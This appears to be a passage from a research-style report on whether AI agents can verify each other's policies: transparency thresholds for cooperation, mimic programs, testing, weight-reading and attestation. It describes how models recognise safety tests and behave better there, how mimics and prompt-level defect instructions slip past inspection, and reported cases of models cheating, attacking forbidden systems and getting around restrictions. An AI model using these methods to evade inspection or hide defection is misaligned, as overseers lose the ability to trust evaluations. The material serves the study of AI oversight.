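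Unlike the original DupocBot, this version is exploitable, because its counterpart may be a program to which it assigned a low probability. Its proofs also establish what each candidate would do if that candidate knew exactly which program it was facing. The real counterpart has only a belief about this and may act differently.

The beliefs gave each candidate program a probability that fell exponentially with its distance from the true program. In one set of simulations, the distance was the number of opponents against which the two programs made different moves. In the other, it was the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the larger program's size.

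To compare these signals, the researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that a signal removes on average:

*t* = 1 − (remaining uncertainty)/log₂ *N*

With *N* = 8 equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. At *t* = 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, which is roughly the uncertainty among three equally likely programs.

The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium when beliefs depended on the programs' moves.

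| Caution level | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Populations below the threshold ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling. Beliefs based on code gave a similar pattern, though at a caution level of 0.5 the threshold was 0.07 instead of 0.14.

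A program with a caution level of 1 cooperated only under full transparency. It requires certainty, and with any less transparency there is still some probability that its counterpart is DefectBot.

These thresholds depend heavily on the caution rule. In the simulations, each program produces a distinct belief at any transparency above 0, and the true program is always the most likely candidate. A program that cooperated whenever DupocBot was the most likely candidate would therefore recognise DupocBot even at a transparency of 0.01. Cooperation fails below the thresholds because the programs only add up probabilities and ignore the other information in the belief. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, since the players have no undetectable deviations there. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always preserves the cooperation that less transparency allowed, since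 it also changes the information that every program acts on.

The library was also fixed, and it contained no program designed to give a misleading signal. The researchers' "troll" programs, which single out a particular target, appeared only in the simulations with full transparency. Of the eight programs, OBot is the defector whose moves most resemble DupocBot's, but it still plays differently against two opponents. A purpose-built mimic could match DupocBot's moves against every opponent except DupocBot itself.

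Beliefs based on code would be easier still to fool. DupocBot returns "cooperate" in only one place, after it finds a proof. Changing that word to "defect" produces a program that always defects but is only one edit away from DupocBot. If the other programs' beliefs leave out this mimic, a signal based on edits will lead them to assign a high probability to DupocBot when they meet the mimic. If their beliefs include it, they will assign nearly equal probabilities to DupocBot and the mimic whichever one they meet. At a caution level of 0.8, they would then reject the real DupocBot too, until the signal became precise enough to detect the one edit.

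## Inspecting learned AI policies

An inspector who has every weight of a neural network may still not know whether the network will cooperate. The weights determine how the network responds to any input, but running it on one input reveals only one response. A policy covers every situation, including ones nobody has tried, so the inspector has to infer most of it.

An inspector can test a very small network on nearly every input. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, used networks that play a repeated game and see only the opponent's last move. If the opponent chooses between two moves each round, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves, and a computer can run the network on all of them. A language model reads text, however, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of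 1,000 pieces each.

A proof could cover every prompt at once. But the proofs that FairBot searches for depend on short, explicit rules in the counterpart's code, and training doesn't produce such rules in a network. Useful proofs about the behaviour of networks with billions of weights are mostly infeasible, so an inspector has to rely on weaker evidence, such as test results, patterns in the weights or internal activity, and knowledge of where the model came from.

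### What a thousand tests can catch

Suppose a policy defects in 1 of 1,000 equally likely situations and cooperates in the rest. A single random test misses the defection with probability 0.999, so 1,000 independent tests all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

That is enough to deter it. If all the situations have the same stakes, the one defection raises the policy's average payoff from 2 to only 2.001, and a single test makes defecting unprofitable. If the stakes in the one situation are so high that the others hardly matter, defecting is worth 3 and cooperating is worth 2, so the policy is worth submitting only if it passes more than two thirds of the time. With 406 tests, it passes less often than that. Rarer defections take more tests to deter, and for a policy that defects in one situation in a million, the same threshold requires about 405,000.

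Real lapses can be about as rare as in this example. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra write the last turn of each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an automated monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object to what the model did. At that rate, about one in 1,600, a random sample of 1,000 of these tasks would have about a 47% chance of including at least one flagged result.

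### Policies that recognise tests

A policy that recognises every test can cooperate in all of them, so no number of tests will catch it. The table shows what happens if the policy that defects in 1 of 1,000 situations recognises some of the tests and cooperates in those.

| Share of tests the policy recognises | Chance that 1,000 tests catch it |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Half | 39% |
| 90% | 10% |
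| All | 0 |

If the policy recognises tests half the time, testing still deters it whatever the stakes. If it recognises them 90% of the time, testing no longer deters it if the stakes in the one situation are high enough. The policy must also recognise real encounters, because it gains nothing if it mistakes them for tests and cooperates.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by searching the reasoning a model writes before it answers for mentions of being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. For this reason, and because it had only three days, Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

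Tests built from real work seem harder to recognise. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, which was still higher than the 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 0.76% in the original traffic. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found the ability to recognise tests in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

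Written reasoning doesn't capture all of a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic acknowledged about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The company has also looked for signs of this awareness inside its models. Its system card for the later Mythos 5.2, quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), connects internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

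*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which a single line telling the model that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

Suppose cheating stands for defection, and an inspector accepts only models that pass ten tests. A model that defected 34% of the time in both tests and real encounters would be accepted 1.6% of the time. If it defected in only 7% of tests but still in 34% of real encounters, it would be accepted 48% of the time. Once accepted, it would average 2.34 against cooperators, but its overall average would be 1.13 because it would be rejected about half the time. Awareness of being tested, on this scale, would weaken the test considerably, but the model would still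 do worse than an honest policy, which gets 2.

Awareness of being tested can also make a well-behaved model look worse. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar cases from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in only 22.8% where they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions. An inspector using this test would reject many policies that behave acceptably in practice.

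### Reading a policy from its weights

An inspector can read a network's weights without running it, so the network can't detect that it is being tested. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that Astra could read a small network's weights as text and name the game the network had learned to play. Crayton then studied the same ability with networks small enough that every answer could be checked exactly.

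Each of Crayton's networks had 1,218 weights and followed a rule for a repeated game, such as tit-for-tat. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-size open model, read the networks without using tools.

| Task | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| Give the network's move after each of 15 histories | 34 of 36 |
| Recover the whole rule, checked on every sequence of up to ten moves | 62 of 66 |
| Write an optimal policy, with every weight in full | 13 of 20 |
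| Write an optimal policy as a rule that a program converts into weights | 20 of 20 |
| Find where an altered network first plays wrongly | 5 of 18 |
| Repair the altered network | 4 of 18 |

Reordering and rescaling a network's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, did little to stop the reader from recovering the rule. In a comparison covering six policies, the reader recovered the rule in all 18 replies about networks altered this way and in all 18 about networks that had learned the same policies through training. Its failures in other replies included a 36-state description of a two-state rule. The description was right for two rounds and wrong afterwards.

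The fault-finding task is the closest to detecting a mimic. Crayton took a network that played well and changed its move in one state, much as a mimic might differ from an honest policy in a single situation. The reader usually failed to find the change. The reader's task was harder than an inspector's in one respect, because it also had to work out the best move, whereas an inspector only needs to find a defection.

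For networks this small, querying a network's behaviour works as well as reading its internals. A simple search program that knew the number of states recovered five of eight rules after 16 queries and all eight after 256. Reading would be more valuable for large networks that can recognise when they are being tested, but the evidence for such networks is weaker.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained networks on games that were not in the MIT study. A network's input layer contains a rough map of where objects appear, and Astra mostly relied on this map. From a network that played Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them, when the player had to choose a separate action to hit them. Astra also audited small language models from their weights alone. It could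 often pick out the one with hidden behaviour but never identified that behaviour.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the MIT study with Claude Opus 5.5 on new networks. Claude named the correct Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts and recognised all ten untrained networks. But when asked which language a network had learned from, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one of the three networks had learned from Python code and another from romanised Japanese. A model that falls back on likely answers is poor at detecting mimics, because the likely answer may be that a policy is honest.

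Some networks are much easier to read. Astra wrote one for the game Breakout by planning an explicit strategy and converting it into weights. Two models independently translated the weights back into programs, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. A player who wants to be trusted could submit a network like this. But not every task has a simple strategy to convert. Astra's handwritten-digit networks averaged 50% accuracy, while a trained network of the same shape reached 97%.

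### Looking inside a running network

Inspectors can also examine activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. According to Kundu's summary of the MIT study, Astra could not tell from weights alone which of two language models had learned to flatter users. It identified the flatterer in all three pairs once it could see which earlier words each model drew on while processing prompts Astra had written. Kundu's Claude succeeded at the same task from weights alone in all six attempts, so reading activations may not always be necessary.

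Inspecting activations may also help evaluators when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated its behavioural audits. The company reported modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It added that suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would be suspicious in real use too.

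Activations only show how a network processes the inputs it receives. If none of those inputs triggers a defection, the inspector may see nothing unusual. In principle, someone can hide behaviour in a network so that inspection does not find it.

### Models from the same family

An agent that can neither test its counterpart nor inspect its internals may still know that both come from the same company or the same original model. This shared origin is good evidence that the two behave similarly, but it doesn't show which behaviours later training has changed.

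Goworek and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may be further-trained versions of one base model, because all three split text into tokens in the same way. But Sol and Astra behave very differently. In the test of respecting warnings, OpenAI found that Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, Sol substantially attacked forbidden decoy systems in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked them. An agent that had learned to trust one of these two models would have little basis for trusting the other.

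### Checking that the inspected model is the one that plays

Two agents with identical weights may behave differently if they have different instructions, tools or memories, and an inspector who saw only the weights would miss those differences. After OpenAI gave Sol a policy telling it when to ask for a user's approval, the rate of harmful outcomes in its workplace tests fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated cybersecurity exercises, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

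Cryptography can help establish which files are in use. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. If an owner publishes the hash of the weights, prompt and memory, others can later detect any substitution in those files. But a hash doesn't show which files a computer is running. To show that, the computer needs a secure chip that measures what it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key the owner can't extract. This is called attestation, and it does part of what the shared computer does in Tennenholtz's model.

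A counterpart that accepts an attestation has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. The signed statement covers only what the chip measures, so it can miss a tool on another server returning different results after the inspection, the agent adding to its memory, or a person replacing the agent's answer before sending it. If the inspector mistook a mimic's weights for an honest policy, the attestation will confirm that those weights are running but won't reveal the mistake.

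Two agents could use attested hashes to follow an exact-copy rule without understanding each other's networks. However, agents that work for different owners will usually have different instructions and memories, so hashes of the complete agents won't match. If the agents compare only hashes of their weights, an owner can put an instruction to defect in the prompt and the agent will still pass the check.

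### Learning while transparent

Some agents keep learning from their encounters after an inspection. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) studied pairs of learning agents that could predict each other exactly.

Each agent's policy consisted of four probabilities: that it would predict its opponent's move before choosing its own, that it would cooperate without a prediction, that it would cooperate after predicting cooperation, and that it would cooperate after predicting defection. Each agent had to act without a prediction with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, so that chains of mutual prediction would end, as in the grounded FairBot. Hutter's Prisoner's Dilemma is the same as the one used here except for its payoff scale, so the payoffs below are converted to match.

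Some agents adjusted their probabilities to raise their own payoff as if the opponent would stay the same. They ended up always defecting. Even when they started close to the grounded FairBot, their cooperation began to decline after a few hundred adjustments. Against an opponent that almost always follows the FairBot rule, unconditional cooperation earns a slightly higher payoff, so the agents stopped checking each other, which removed their incentive to cooperate. Populations of FairBots drift in the same direction.

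Other agents were opponent-aware, meaning that they also calculated how their own changes would affect the opponent's next adjustment. Two such agents averaged 1.98 out of a possible 2 over 100 runs with a suitable setting for how strongly they anticipated the opponent's learning, but 1.39 with a setting ten times higher.

Hutter's agents could predict each other perfectly because a formula gave their behaviour from eight numbers in total. Later experiments gave learners less information. In the 2023 study of similarity-based cooperation, neural networks saw only a similarity score and needed special preparation to reach even partial cooperation. The weight-reading studies of 2026 examine whether one model can work out another network's policy from its weights at all, and none had two such models learn while playing each other.

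### The cost of being readable

Transparency was less helpful in Hutter's second game, chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, which gives the one who goes straight a payoff of 3 and the other −1. If both swerve, each gets 2. A collision is the worst outcome for both, with a payoff of −4 each.

When one opponent-aware agent anticipated its opponent's learning three times as strongly as the other did, it scored 2.30 on average and the other scored −0.02. In one such pairing, the winner moved towards always going straight, and its opponent learned to swerve. Being predictable helps an agent that will punish defection but hurts one that will give way.

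Threateners can also exploit a readable policy. An agent might refuse small demands but give in when refusing would be disastrous. A threatener who can read its policy can find the point at which it gives in and make a threat just large enough to work. An agent may therefore want to show how it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma while concealing how it responds to threats, which is difficult if both depend on the same weights.

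Publishing a policy's weights lets competitors copy the model and lets anyone search privately for inputs that make it cooperate when it shouldn't. Owners could limit these risks by letting an inspector's program examine the policy and disclose only "accept" or "reject". The program could run in a sealed environment or analyse an encrypted copy of the policy, although encryption requires far more computation. The owner would need to be sure what the program tests, because a yes or no could also reveal whether the agent would give in to a particular threat.

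### Whether partial inspection deters mimics

One view is that partial inspection makes mimicry possible again. In theory, a single change that the counterpart can't observe is enough to break cooperation, and a large network has many places for one. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that each generation of models is better at detecting tests. Reading weights can't yet make up for this, since it has failed to identify hidden behaviour even in small language models.

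The opposing view is that inspection doesn't have to be perfect. If honest policies always pass, catching one mimic in three is enough to make mimicry unprofitable. A mimic also gains at most 1 more per encounter than an honest policy, and building one that reliably passes several kinds of inspection may cost more than that. But an owner can use the same model many times, so a mimic that costs 10,000 to build and always passes can recover that cost in 10,000 encounters, which is not many for a widely used AI system.

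Using a mimic widely also gives its victims more chances to expose it. Suppose each defection has a 1% chance of becoming public, after which everyone rejects the model. The mimic then lasts 100 encounters on average and earns 300 in total. An honest model earns that much in 150 encounters and can keep earning afterward. Partial inspection combined with public exposure is therefore a strong deterrent in ordinary, repeated business, as long as the owner can't easily return with a new model that people trust just as much.

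The threat of exposure does not deter defection when one encounter matters more than all later ones combined. The owner of a mimic can let it behave honestly until that encounter and accept the loss of its reputation afterwards. Inspection then has to detect the defection in advance, in a situation that may never have occurred before, and current evidence gives little reason to expect it to succeed.
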